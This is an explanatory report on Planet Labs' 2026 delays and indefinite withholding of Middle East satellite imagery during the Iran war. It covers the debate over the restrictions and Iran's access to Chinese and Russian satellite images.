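# Planet Labs' satellite image delays and the verification of events in the 2026 Iran war

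## What Planet Labs sells, and what it withheld from March to December 2026

Planet Labs PBC is a San Francisco company that photographs the Earth from orbit and sells the pictures. Former NASA scientists founded it in 2010. Its customers include governments, armed forces, commodity traders, insurers, researchers and many newsrooms. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, its images became one of the main ways people outside the region could see the damage.

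Over the next five weeks the company restricted that supply in three steps. On 6 March it began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days. Around 9 March it extended the delay to two weeks and added Iran. On 4 April, at the request of the US government, it suspended public access to recent images of the region indefinitely. It reopened much of the archive in early July. Planet said it wanted to keep recent images from anyone targeting American and allied forces, an explanation that some have defended and others have doubted.

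### Satellite images as a product

The detail in a satellite image depends first on its resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Planet flies several kinds of satellite, and *PLANET LABS PBC*, from the investor newsletter eaapartners, lists resolutions of 3 to 5 metres for the SuperDoves and 40 centimetres for the newer Pelicans. A 4.5-metre family car spans about eleven pixels in a Pelican image but only about one in a SuperDove image, too little to identify it as a car. SuperDove images can still show a smoke plume, a burnt-out warehouse or that a ship has left its berth.

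Planet has no close rival in revisit rate, which is how often a fleet photographs the same place. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), the fullest published account of the restrictions, counts more than 200 satellites, which can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. Much high-resolution imagery is taken only when a customer "tasks" a satellite, or asks the operator to point it at a given spot, so somebody must already know that the spot matters. Planet's daily coverage also builds up an archive of places nobody had thought to ask about. After an explosion, an analyst can often compare images from the day before and the day after to see the damage and establish when it happened.

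The alternatives to Planet's images all have drawbacks. The European Union's Copernicus satellites publish free images, but Christoph Koettl, a visual investigations journalist at the New York Times, told BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, that they are too blurry to tell vehicles apart and that Planet's advantage is "imaging almost every place on Earth once a day" (Murphy, *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*). Airbus sells much sharper pictures for a few hundred dollars each, according to CJR, which is workable for one building but expensive for monitoring a coastline every day. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites use radar pulses, so unlike optical cameras such as Planet's they can take images at night and through cloud and smoke, but those images take more skill to read. Sam Lair, who studies weapons programmes at the James Martin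 Center for Nonproliferation Studies, said researchers' main difficulty during the war was "cadence and revisit rate rather than quality".

Planet's high-resolution images normally reach customers a few hours after capture, according to Arana's (2026) AFP report, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* notes that private operators are not obliged to release their data promptly, and that their choices about when, how and to whom they release it give them political influence.

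Newsrooms use the pictures for open-source investigation (OSINT), which means establishing facts from material that anyone can obtain, such as satellite images, social media video and maps. On 28 February, within hours of the war's start, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. No outside reporter could reach the site. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes how teams at several news organisations used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had struck the building, and video to identify the type of missile.

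Such work depends heavily on the length of the verification gap, the time between a claim about an event and when outsiders can check it against independent evidence. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, told GIJN that a delay mainly lowers the certainty investigators can reach quickly. Until an image arrives, they can still publish, but with more qualifications.

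### The 96-hour delay

Planet announced its first restriction on Friday 6 March, a week into the war. The company would wait 96 hours after capture before adding new images of the affected area to its archive. Authorised government users kept immediate access. AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026) quotes a customer notice that covered the Gulf states and adjacent conflict zones, "not including Iran". The wording in CJR also names Iraq and Kuwait. Planet warned that the area might change as the conflict did.

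So in theory, a subscriber could still see images of Tehran the same afternoon but had to wait until the following week for images of Kuwait City. This fits Planet's stated purpose, since the allied personnel it wanted to protect were stationed around the Gulf and not in Iran.

One report conflicts with the terms of the delay, which exempted Iran and applied only to new images. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarising an article in The Economist, describes a researcher who found on 6 March that images of Iran's coastline, available a day earlier, had gone. Planet may have drawn the zone to include the northern shore of the Gulf, and may have applied the four-day rule to all images less than four days old, including those it had already published. Either would be easy to do in software and easy to leave out of a short notice. The account rests on one anonymous researcher and concerns only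 the coast. It is a reason to doubt that the exemption fully covered Iran's coast, but hardly enough to conclude that Planet withheld images of the whole country.

### The 14-day delay

Three days later, Planet imposed a second restriction, which lengthened the hold to 14 days and added "all of Iran and nearby allied bases" to the area covered.

News reports date this step to 9, 10 or 11 March, and the best evidence is for the 9th. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) quotes the customer note, which a Planet spokesperson had shared, and says Planet sent it on 9 March. A Reuters report carried in Arab News' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) also dates the notice to customers to Monday the 9th. AFP dated the announcement to Tuesday the 10th, and CJR to the 11th. The later dates probably reflect when the news reached each newsroom.

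Planet held back publication of new images. The Washington Post's report, reprinted by The Spokesman-Review as *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, describes a two-week hold on new images in the company's commercial archive. The satellites kept photographing the region every day, so Planet had images to release when it reopened access in July.

Planet called the measure temporary. During the war in Gaza it had imposed a 30-day delay while continuing to cover the territory extensively, according to AFP. The two-week delay was shorter, but on 9 March it was longer than the Iran war had lasted, which was nine days. Planet did not withdraw every image less than 14 days old. Arana found that on 10 March the newest Planet images for a zone running from Egypt to the Gulf states, Turkey and Djibouti dated from 6 March, which is what a 96-hour delay would have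 allowed. If Planet had withdrawn everything less than 14 days old, the newest image would have dated from late February, before the first strike.

### The indefinite withhold

On Saturday 4 April, Planet wrote to its customers again, saying that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely and that it would comply. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that the company expected the policy to last until the conflict ended.

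Planet replaced the fixed delay with what it called managed access, under which it would release images case by case, for urgent and mission-critical needs or in the public interest. The Wire's *Trump Asks Satellite Imaging Firm Planet Labs to Indefinitely Withhold Visuals* (2026) notes that the policy did not affect the rest of the world.

Planet Labs would not tell BBC Verify how far the closed area extended. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) lists all of Iran, the Gulf states and other active conflict zones in the region. Murphy's team checked the map in its subscriber portal and found that the closure appeared to cover most of the Middle East, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza. That check is better evidence of what was actually closed than any summary of the policy, but it covers only the days on which the team looked.

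Planet also applied the withhold retroactively, "from March 9, 2026" according to the customer email that The Wire quotes. Reuters, the BBC and TheWrap all give that date, while CJR gives 8 March "local time" and notes that many outlets reported the 9th. Both dates may refer to the same moment, because midnight in Greenwich at the start of 9 March was still the afternoon of 8 March in San Francisco. CJR does not specify whose local time it means, so this is a guess, and the email's date is safer to use.

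The new policy's retroactive clause cut off access to nearly two weeks of pictures that had already been available to subscribers, because by 4 April the 14-day delay had run out for everything taken up to about 21 March.

On an investor call on 4 June, Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, complained that people had mischaracterised the policy. Alta Grove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026) quotes him as saying that "all our core customers" still had access to the area "straight away", and that the company supplied media clients as needed where this would cause no security problem. Marshall did not define a core customer, but the phrase very likely refers mainly to governments, because defence and intelligence is by far the largest part of Planet's business. Newspapers and human rights groups had to ask for access.

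### The July reopening

The withholding lasted three months. Planet restored public access to roughly 250,000 high-resolution images taken from 9 March onward, as Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) reported on 5 July. A Russian-language report of the release, Кенер's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026), is time-stamped the evening of 4 July. BBC journalists quickly used the archive to survey damage at Iranian military sites.

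The trade publication SatNews says Planet quietly rolled back the restrictions. It also calls the episode "shutter control", but that term means the US government's power, under a company's licence, to order it to stop collecting or releasing images. Planet described the April request as voluntary, so the label is wrong.

### When a subscriber could see four strikes

Specific dates show how these rules affect an ordinary subscriber with no government status and no special request. The examples assume that a Planet satellite passes over in clear weather on the day of each strike. If a strike comes after that day's pass, the wait is a day longer.

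| Strike | Rule on that day | First visible | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 2 March | None | 2 March, within hours | Remains available |
| Iran, 7 March | 96-hour delay, Iran exempt | 7 March on paper, perhaps as late as 21 March | Remains available |
| Iran, 12 March | 14-day delay | 26 March | Closed on 4 April, open again by early July |
| Iran, 28 March | 14-day delay | By early July (first due on 11 April) | Available |

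The Kuwaiti case is close to a real one. On 2 March, CNN published satellite imagery of a still-smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike. A subscriber could have seen such an image the same day, but four days later, an image of the same port would have been subject to the 96-hour delay.

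It is unclear when the image of the 7 March strike became available. Under the notice of 6 March, Iran was exempt and the image should have been up within hours. But if the zone that Arana checked on 10 March included Iran, nothing taken on the 7th was on view three days later, and the report of the vanished coastline suggests the same. At worst, the 14-day delay held the image until 21 March. The April closure did not then cover it, because it was older than the cut-off. But if the strike came late on 7 March and was photographed only on the 8th, whether the closure covered the image depends on which cut-off date is right, since CJR's differs from everyone else's by a day.

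Planet released its image from 12 March on 26 March, left it available for nine days and then restricted it again for three months. An analyst who downloaded it in those nine days could presumably keep using the file, but one who started on the story on 5 April had to ask Planet for it.

The 28 March image was a week from release when Planet began withholding images indefinitely. The earliest release date that reports support is 4 July, 98 days after the strike, and that assumes the image was among the 250,000 that Planet restored. The wait would have been two weeks under the 14-day delay and a few hours under the normal service.

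### Vantor's separate controls

None of these dates applies to Vantor, the other large American supplier, which was called Maxar Technologies until recently. Vantor had restricted images of US bases and other sensitive sites for years before the war. It has also limited images of Ukraine taken after 2022, according to Hvylya's summary of The Economist. During a conflict it may tighten what it calls enhanced access controls. These limit who can order new images, or buy old ones, of areas where US, NATO and allied forces are operating or which adversaries are actively targeting. In March it confirmed that such controls were in force for parts of the Middle East.

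Planet delayed its customers' access to images, whereas Vantor limits which customers can have them. Vantor told the Washington Post in March that it would not delay images of Iran and the wider region distributed to journalists through its News Bureau programme. It added that it had never shared images of US, NATO or allied forces with news outlets. A reporter might therefore get a sharp, recent Vantor image of a bombed Iranian base but not of a bombed American one. Vantor also has contracts with fewer news organisations than Planet does, and CJR found that Vantor's one-off releases of Gulf images stopped within days of an early March blog post in which the company had praised the value of widely available imagery.

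Only Planet extended its delay from four days to two weeks, so several March headlines about "satellite companies" curbing access together are only loosely accurate. In April, Vantor told Reuters that the US government had not contacted it, which is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the request had gone to all providers.

### Access in late 2026

The July reopening did not restore the market conditions of February. On 28 August, Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) still described restrictions on images of Iran and Gaza as a current problem.

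On 6 October Apollo Mapping, which resells images from several operators, including Planet, Vantor and Airbus, sent its customers *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*. It said that for six months clients had run into zones where it could not deliver high-resolution images, mostly in the Middle East but also in parts of Europe and North America. The zones had "shrunk significantly" in recent weeks as tensions eased, but some remained, and the company offered to check any area of interest that clients sent in. Apollo Mapping did not specify which operators' zones it meant, so the notice cannot establish what Planet alone was doing.

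Some current Planet images were reaching the press by then. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) includes a Planet image of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September. It is unclear from the caption whether the image came from the ordinary archive or a case-by-case release.

That report is one of several stories that trace back to an opinion video the New York Times published on 11 November, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026). In it, the open-source researcher Ollie Ballinger looks back on a blackout lasting "much of this year" and argues that government pressure was behind it. The stories concern that blackout, though a quick reading can suggest a new clampdown in November. Abdel-Ghani's article appeared on 12 November. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access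 to Middle East Imagery* (2026) repeated the argument on 29 November and added that Planet had by then partially restored access.

By 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) had repeated the story in the present tense, saying that companies are "restricting" access. It also misidentified Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, as its current head. None of these reports cites a new notice to customers. Their only forward-looking item is the House Intelligence Committee's request for a plan to regulate the industry, which restricts nothing yet. On this evidence, Planet's last known new restriction is still the one from 4 April, and in early December 2026 much of the wartime archive was open, while some areas were still subject to limits that no operator had publicly mapped.

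## Four views of the restrictions

When Planet reopened its archive in July, people who use or study satellite images had been arguing for four months about whether it should have withheld them. Planet and some US officials said recent pictures could help Iran attack people. Some critics said the restrictions hid the war from the public more than from Iran. Others said the restrictions made it easier to spread forged images. Sam Lair, the weapons researcher, defended a two-week delay but doubted the case for an indefinite one.

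Each of these four positions combines a factual claim with a value judgement. People who agree on every fact, including whether Iran could have used a Planet image to aim a missile, may still disagree about how much danger to soldiers a country should accept so that its citizens can see a war promptly.

### Protecting people from attack

Planet gave its fullest explanation in the 9 March notice announcing the 14-day delay. According to Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026), the company said it was balancing "operational security needs and our transparency mission". After consulting experts inside and outside government, Planet had decided to keep adversaries from using its images to target allied and NATO personnel and civilians. It also cited "genuine concerns of use of Planet data over Iran", according to CBS News, and said it would resume normal service as soon as conditions allowed.

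A Planet spokesperson told Reuters, in a report carried by Arab News, that the danger was "uncontrolled distribution", in which a hostile force might get images that Planet had sold to somebody else. The company did not suggest that it was selling images to Iran. Its standard was that its images should not contribute "in any way" to attacks on allied and NATO personnel and civilians.

Satellite images can help an attacker before a strike by showing where aircraft, radars or living quarters are. They can also help afterwards with battle damage assessment, which is judging what a strike hit and whether the target still works. Planet mentioned that use when it announced the 96-hour delay. Suppose Iran fires at four radars on a Gulf base and destroys two. An image published that evening would let Iran aim the next night's missiles at the two that survived, while a two-week delay would give the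 crews time to move or shield them.

Jeffrey Lewis, who works with Lair at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, thought commercial images had become good and plentiful enough to help with both tasks. Hvylya's *Planet Labs extends satellite blackout over Middle East*, which summarises The Economist, also reports his explanation that the usual delay of 24 or 48 hours was no longer enough because nobody had prepared for a long war. Iran's earlier attacks had been single events, but now it was firing wave after wave, so a picture of Monday's damage could still matter on Thursday.

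Vantor gave much the same reasons for its older controls. It told Breaking Defense that misuse of its images was more dangerous because they were sharper and more precisely located than others. Defense One's *US must adjust to Iran’s use of commercial satellite photos* (2026) reports that in April Vantor cited a responsibility not to "inadvertently increase risks" to civilians or to American and allied forces. Vantor had promised in March not to delay News Bureau images, but by April it said its controls included slower News Bureau distribution in the Persian Gulf. Either the policy had changed or the promise had never fully covered the Gulf.

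Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, made the most detailed case in Congress for the restrictions. In April he wrote to the Pentagon about a Chinese company that had published labelled pictures of American aircraft at a base in the region. The committee's *Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of U.S. Military Assets to China* (2026) quotes him as calling such images "targeting data for enemy forces" when they are precise and nearly live. He accepted that commercial imagery may serve the public interest "in some cases", but he wanted Airbus, which he suspected of supplying the pictures, to "follow suit" with the American companies. Airbus denied the allegation.

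Ballinger and Toombs, who oppose the restrictions, acknowledge that this worry was widespread. According to Militarnyi's summary of their piece, people in the administration and in Congress suspected that Iran had used commercial images to choose targets.

Two American generals shared the concern but treated exposure as something for armed forces to adapt to, rather than asking the supplier to stop. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said that the rest of the world could now watch the whole planet almost around the clock, and that American forces had to be able to operate under those conditions. General Chance Saltzman, the chief of the Space Force, said on 1 April that leaders could try to tell companies what to do, but that the growing difficulty of hiding military operations was "just the way it is". He wanted war games to include an enemy who buys commercial images.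 Neither general criticised Planet in these remarks.

Marshall refined the company's argument on the 4 June investor call. By then the hold had become a commercial problem. Alta Grove reports that competitors were citing it as an advantage for themselves, and that at least one prospective customer had cited it too. The trade report describes Marshall's complaint with the word "mischaracterised", which is stronger than what he said. According to the call transcript, he told a Morgan Stanley analyst that the media reporting had "confused a little bit" the question of who still had access. He first said that "all" core customers did, then a few sentences later said "most".

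Marshall's main point was that the restriction was "really about publication". A navy or an insurer can study yesterday's image privately, but Iran can see any image a newspaper prints. He described managed access for the media as a "push model", closer to what other imaging companies use. He added that articles continued to appear and that Planet intended to unwind the policy as the conflict resolved.

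This distinction answers the objection that Planet had stopped serving the region. It also means the restrictions mostly burdened people who wanted to publish.

The protection argument therefore depends on the factual claim that openly available recent images would have reached Iranian forces and made their attacks more effective. It also depends on a value judgement, expressed in the words "in any way", that even a small chance of helping to kill someone outweighs the public's interest in seeing the pictures quickly. A person could believe the risk was real and still find this standard too strict, since newspapers print many things in wartime that an enemy might find useful.

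### Hiding the war from the public

Victoria Samson, who directs work on space security at the nonprofit Secure World Foundation, said the indefinite withhold seemed to limit Americans' ability to understand the war "as opposed to having an impact on the battlefield", as Gohd reported in *'It probably will start a precedent'* (2026). She also pointed to losses unrelated to military secrets, since aid groups use the images to follow refugees and others use them to locate damage or monitor farmland.

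Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar (now Vantor), told CJR that he would like to think the restrictions were meant to protect American troops. But the administration's conduct in general had led him to think the aim was "more about restricting our own view of what's going on". Greer has a stake in the debate as a co-founder of Common Space, a nonprofit that hopes to launch a satellite for humanitarian and journalistic use and base it outside US control.

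According to Militarnyi, Ballinger and Toombs object partly because the restrictions reached beyond American bases to places such as Gaza and southern Lebanon. A picture of a ruined Lebanese village does not obviously help anyone attack an American base. But Planet's stated aim also covered allied personnel and civilians, and Israel was fighting in Lebanon.

Ballinger and Toombs also point out that the restrictions came after journalists had used satellite images, in the first days of the war, to show what American strikes had done to civilian sites and that American bases had suffered more damage than the administration had admitted. They cite the former US space official Kevin O'Connell, who said that foreign competitors, some of them Chinese, quickly offered pictures of the same places. If so, the enemy could still get images that journalists and aid workers could not.

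Abdel-Ghani's headline presents this argument as a New York Times finding, but the argument deserves only as much weight as an opinion piece by two named people.

Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that outside checking matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after an attack, "when narratives are still contested". Governments make their claims in those hours, while news audiences are paying attention. A correction two weeks later reaches fewer people and has to change what they already believe. This argument does not depend on anyone's motive. Without early images, Strick said, the attack on the school in Minab might have remained a disputed claim instead of becoming a documented event.

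By his reckoning, even the mildest of Planet's three restrictions, the 96-hour delay, was too long, because it lasted a day beyond the period he describes.

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, took the opposite view, saying of the Minab strike that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen", GIJN reports. In Strick's view, leaving the question to the government means trusting a party to the war just when others should be checking its claims.

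Samson also worried about the next war, expecting the withholding of images to set a bad precedent for transparency. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, called the limits "business as usual" because companies had restricted images of Gaza and Ukraine before. He said the only difference was that the public now knew. CJR accepts that there were earlier cases but considers the area and length of these restrictions unprecedented.

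The people in this camp make two factual claims. The first is that the public lost more than Iran did, which could be tested by comparing what each could still see. The second is that somebody wanted that result, which would take documents or testimony from those who made the request to establish. Samson's and Strick's arguments need only the first claim, while Greer's depends on the second. They all believe that citizens have a strong right to check their own government's account of a war during the war, even at some military risk.

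### Leaving room for fakes

Other critics were more concerned about fabricated images than about the loss of real ones. DW's *Fact check* (2026) argued on 29 March that limits on high-resolution images had created a vacuum that fabricated images were increasingly filling. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* made the same connection and added that satellite pictures often serve as proof that a strike succeeded. Anyone who wants to claim a false success therefore has good reason to fabricate a satellite picture.

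Hvylya's *Real satellite images vanish over the Middle East* summarises The Economist's more specific explanation of how the restrictions help propagandists. To expose a forged picture of a wrecked radar, a fact-checker needs a genuine picture of that radar taken after the alleged attack. If the companies withhold those pictures, fact-checkers have nothing recent to compare with the forgery, and propagandists can publish it with little fear of quick exposure.

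A case from outside the war shows how the comparison works when images are available. News reports of a militant attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, on 29 January included a picture with smoke and fires added by AI. Vantor's GeoEye-1 satellite had photographed the airport the same day. By matching features on the ground, the company found that the picture was fake and showed a different airport, according to ISS Tracker's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*. Under a 14-day delay, a newsroom relying on the public archive could not have made that comparison until 12 February.

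Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, told AFP that in a war it is very hard to know whether an enemy's strikes have succeeded, and that open-source investigators had offered a way to find out from public satellite images. In The Decoder's paraphrase of the rest of his argument, forgers now exploit the trust those investigators earned. They set up accounts that look like the work of open-source analysts and post AI-generated satellite images as intelligence. By this argument, fakes succeed partly because people trust real satellite images, and that trust would help the fakes even if no real images were missing.

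Two specialists told DW why audiences are easy to fool. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification at the Greek institute CERTH, said that most people have very little experience of satellite images and would probably not notice a small change. Brady Africk, an open-source analyst, said that people assume these images are hard to fake because they are hard to capture. Neither weakness depends on Planet's release policy, so one can accept both explanations and still doubt that the delays made matters worse.

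The critics assume that with normal access, fewer fakes would have circulated, or they would have spread less before someone exposed them. That causal claim needs testing. The critics also think a company that withholds images should count other people's lies among the harms of its decision. Planet could accept the causal claim and reply that a false picture on social media does less harm than an accurate missile strike. DW and The Economist both made their case in March, when the delay was 14 days, so their criticism applies to temporary restrictions as well as indefinite ones.

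### Two weeks, but not indefinitely

Lair accepted Planet's basic reasoning and welcomed its openness about what it was doing. "You don't want adversaries using commercial imagery for targeting," he told CJR. But he thought a two-week delay solved that problem, and he was not sure withholding images indefinitely added anything.

The likely reasoning is that images lose military value as they age. Aircraft, missile batteries and ships move, so a missile aimed using a two-week-old picture may hit a place the target has left. Moolenaar's complaint about "near-real-time" images fits this reasoning, since the term describes a day-old picture much better than a three-month-old one.

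Planet's indefinite restriction covered only images from about 9 March onward, so what it withheld was evidence of change: new damage, repairs and the arrival or departure of forces. A defender of the longer restriction could say that pictures of buildings, runways and fuel tanks stay useful because these do not move, but anyone could still find their positions in images from February. Some of the withheld evidence might help Iran plan further attacks even after two weeks, particularly where repairs were slow. Reporters need the same evidence to show what the war has done.

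Lair guessed that the restriction became indefinite because open-source work had revealed embarrassing things about the conflict, including images of dead schoolgirls and American service members. This is close to Greer's view of the motive, but Lair's argument about time doesn't depend on it. A two-week delay could be long enough even if everyone involved in extending it acted in good faith.

Lair and Strick disagree about the 14-day delay. Strick's three days end long before an image is released, but Lair accepts that loss to keep fresh images from an attacker. He claims that most of the military danger has passed after two weeks, and he thinks that a restriction, to be proportionate, should last only as long as the danger that justifies it. Planet measured the danger differently in April, when it tied the end of the withhold to the end of the conflict rather than the age of each image.

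### An objection to the dependence on satellite images

The four views are about who should see satellite images, and when. Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm in war, objected that investigators depend too heavily on these images. She values Planet's images, which have helped Airwars challenge official accounts. But she said the blackout had exposed "a much bigger problem". Investigators were coming to need costly commercial imagery to tell a story of harm and to convince people with the power to act.

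If Tripp is right, restoring access would not solve the larger problem. A family whose house was bombed would still need someone with a subscription to make its account credible. Strick partly agrees, and calls reliance on a single supplier with large defence contracts "clearly fragile". He wants prompt images from more dependable sources, whereas Tripp objects to how much authority such images have.

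Tripp's argument suggests that some of the harm came from habits that investigators and their readers already had, though she does not defend Planet's restrictions.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact:

1. **Did withholding the images deny Iran anything?** Planet's case requires that it did. Samson and O'Connell doubt it, and Lair thinks that any benefit came mostly from the first two weeks. Scientific American notes that neither Planet nor the United States has a monopoly on satellite images, so the answer depends on what Iran could get elsewhere, and how soon.

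2. **What did the restrictions cost independent verification?** Marshall says that media clients still received images and that articles continued to appear. Strick says that outsiders lost the hours in which checking does most good. The test is which findings came late, which were less certain and which never came at all.

3. **Did missing images help AI-made fakes?** DW, The Decoder and The Economist say that they did. Fakes that appeared during the restrictions are not enough to prove it, because forgers were also active when images were available. The useful evidence is whether a timely real picture would have stopped a particular fake or shortened its life.

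4. **Who really decided?** In March a Planet spokesperson called the 14-day delay "Planet's decision", as The Spokesman-Review reports, and in April the company said that it was complying with a government request. The protection argument can succeed whoever made the choice. Greer's charge needs the government to have had a decisive part in it, and to have wanted something other than safety.

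## Did withholding the images deny Iran anything

Planet's restrictions could protect people only if they kept useful information from Iranian forces. Whether they did depends on how quickly an image stops being useful to an attacker and what Iran could get elsewhere in the meantime. Reports since April describe an Iranian-controlled satellite with half-metre resolution, additional images from Chinese companies, and help from Russia. Nobody has publicly shown that Iran used an image from Planet or any other American company.

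### How an image loses military value

Images of ships go out of date fastest. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometres in a day, so a day-old image gives only a rough idea of where it is. Aircraft can leave a base within the hour, while troops and mobile missile batteries may stay in one place for days or weeks.

Fixed sites were already visible in pre-war images, which Planet never withdrew. In September, the Israeli news site Ynet illustrated an article with a pre-war Planet image of Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, where Iran had killed three American soldiers in July.

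Images used to assess battle damage fall between these extremes. They are most useful before the next attack and become less useful as the defender repairs or replaces what was hit, which may take a day for a cratered runway and many months for a large radar.

The table compares Planet's three restrictions on this basis. The entries are rough judgements, because a ship may sit in port for a month and a battery may move every night.

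| What the image shows | Released after 4 days | Released after 14 days | Never released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships and aircraft | Mostly out of date | Out of date | Adds almost no protection |
| Troops and mobile batteries | Often still accurate | Often out of date | Adds a little |
| Recent strike damage | Too late for the next attack, useful for later ones | Useful where repairs are slow | Hides slow repairs |
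| Buildings and runways | Still accurate | Still accurate | Adds little, because older images show them |

The 96-hour delay therefore gave ships and aircraft most of the available protection. Extending it to 14 days mainly helped units that stay put for a week or so, and crews repairing damage. Withholding images indefinitely added much less, which supports Lair's view that two weeks was enough, except for damage that took longer to repair.

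### The satellite Iran bought from a Chinese company

Iran's best-documented source of satellite images is TEE-01B, a Chinese satellite. In September 2024, the Aerospace Force of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which runs Iran's ballistic missiles and drones, agreed to buy control of it for about $36.6 million. The Financial Times revealed the purchase in an investigation carried by the Irish Times, *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026). The reporters relied on leaked Iranian military documents, including time-stamped lists of coordinates, and an analysis of the satellite's orbit.

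TEE-01B has a resolution of about half a metre, so a refuelling plane 40 metres long spans about 80 pixels in its images. Noor-3, previously the IRGC's most advanced military satellite, has an estimated resolution of 5 metres, so the same plane would span only eight. The resolution of Planet's SuperDoves is little better than Noor-3's, while its Pelicans are slightly sharper than TEE-01B.

The satellite photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 13, 14 and 15 March. On 14 March President Trump confirmed that Iran had hit American planes there, and the attack damaged five refuelling aircraft. Planet's 14-day delay was in force by then, so subscribers could not have seen an image Planet took on 13 March until 27 March. Iran had its own pictures from all three days, so the delay could have denied it only additional images of the base that week.

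The logs also list bases in Jordan, Kuwait and Djibouti, places near the US Fifth Fleet's base in Bahrain, and civilian sites such as a desalination plant in the United Arab Emirates. The purchase included the use of ground stations run by Emposat, a Beijing company with a network in several parts of the world. Attacks had hit Iran's own ground stations in 2025 and 2026. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, pointed out that missiles could easily reach those stations, but "you can't just hit a Chinese ground station located in another country".

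Beijing called the account untrue, according to the Reuters report in Prothom Alo, *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*. The French institute Ifri (2026) concluded that Iran had used TEE-01B to choose targets and assess the damage, but it cites the Financial Times, so it may not be independent confirmation.

Iran also has Khayyam, which Russia built and launched in 2022. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* estimates its resolution at about 0.7 metres from pictures Iran has released. If that is right, TEE-01B was a smaller improvement than the comparison with Noor-3 suggests. But the article also says that Russia probably operates Khayyam, and that attacks destroyed the Iranian stations that could have received its images directly. Iran may have depended on Russia to pass them on.

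### Chinese suppliers, Russian help and the May sanctions

On 8 May the US government imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies over satellite images. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of that date makes a different accusation against each:

- **The Earth Eye**, the company that sold TEE-01B, "provided satellite imagery to Iran" during the war.
- **Chang Guang Satellite Technology** photographed American and allied military facilities "to support Iranian imagery requests".
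- **MizarVision**, whose legal name is Meentropy Technology, "published open-source images" of American military activity.

Only the first two accusations describe a supplier working for Iran. The department sanctioned MizarVision for publishing, but did so under the clause on arms-related assistance to Iran that it also used against The Earth Eye. Washington thus treated open publication as help to an enemy, much as Planet had in March.

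The notice identifies no particular image, date or strike, so outsiders cannot check its allegations. It does show what the US government was prepared to allege formally. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* described the measures as vague and unlikely to have much effect.

Later American statements suggest the supply continued. On 17 July, Iranian missiles hit a residential compound at Muwaffaq Salti, killing three soldiers and wounding four. Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which US officials said Iran had obtained high-resolution images from Chinese sources before and after the attack. The officials did not name the suppliers or accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. Beijing rejected the allegation and asked for evidence.

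Within three days of that attack, Iran published high-resolution images of damage in three parts of the base. Even Planet's shortest restriction would have held an image back for longer than that.

The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued on 24 August, says that an Iranian company, Dadenegar Startup Studio, supported Iran's targeting and battle damage assessment during the war, using commercial Chinese images "for some of these efforts".

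A month later CNN reported a "dramatic improvement" in Iranian targeting over several months, as quoted in Political Wire's *Chinese Intelligence Aiding Iran’s Targeting of U.S. Sites* (2026). The Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews says CNN's information came from four people familiar with American intelligence assessments, and adds that Chinese data helped Iran time drone launches against ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Old images are least useful for targeting ships, so if the report is right, Iran was getting very recent data.

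Much less is public about Russia. The Washington Post reported early in the war that Moscow was giving Iran targeting information. When reporters asked Defense Secretary Hegseth about adversaries sharing intelligence, he said some were providing information they shouldn't, and that "ultimately we move things around". He did not name Russia. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 18, 2026* (2026) judged that Russia and China were both probably supporting Iranian attacks on American bases. None of these accounts specifies how many Russian images Iran received or how old they were, and The Space Review calls the extent of the supply unclear.

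### MizarVision and the resale of Western images

MizarVision, an analysis company founded in Hangzhou in 2021, uses AI to find and label ships, aircraft and missile defences in satellite images that others have taken. The company itself, not an account that impersonated it, posted the positions of American forces on Chinese social media before and during the war. Its posts prompted Moolenaar's letter to the Pentagon.

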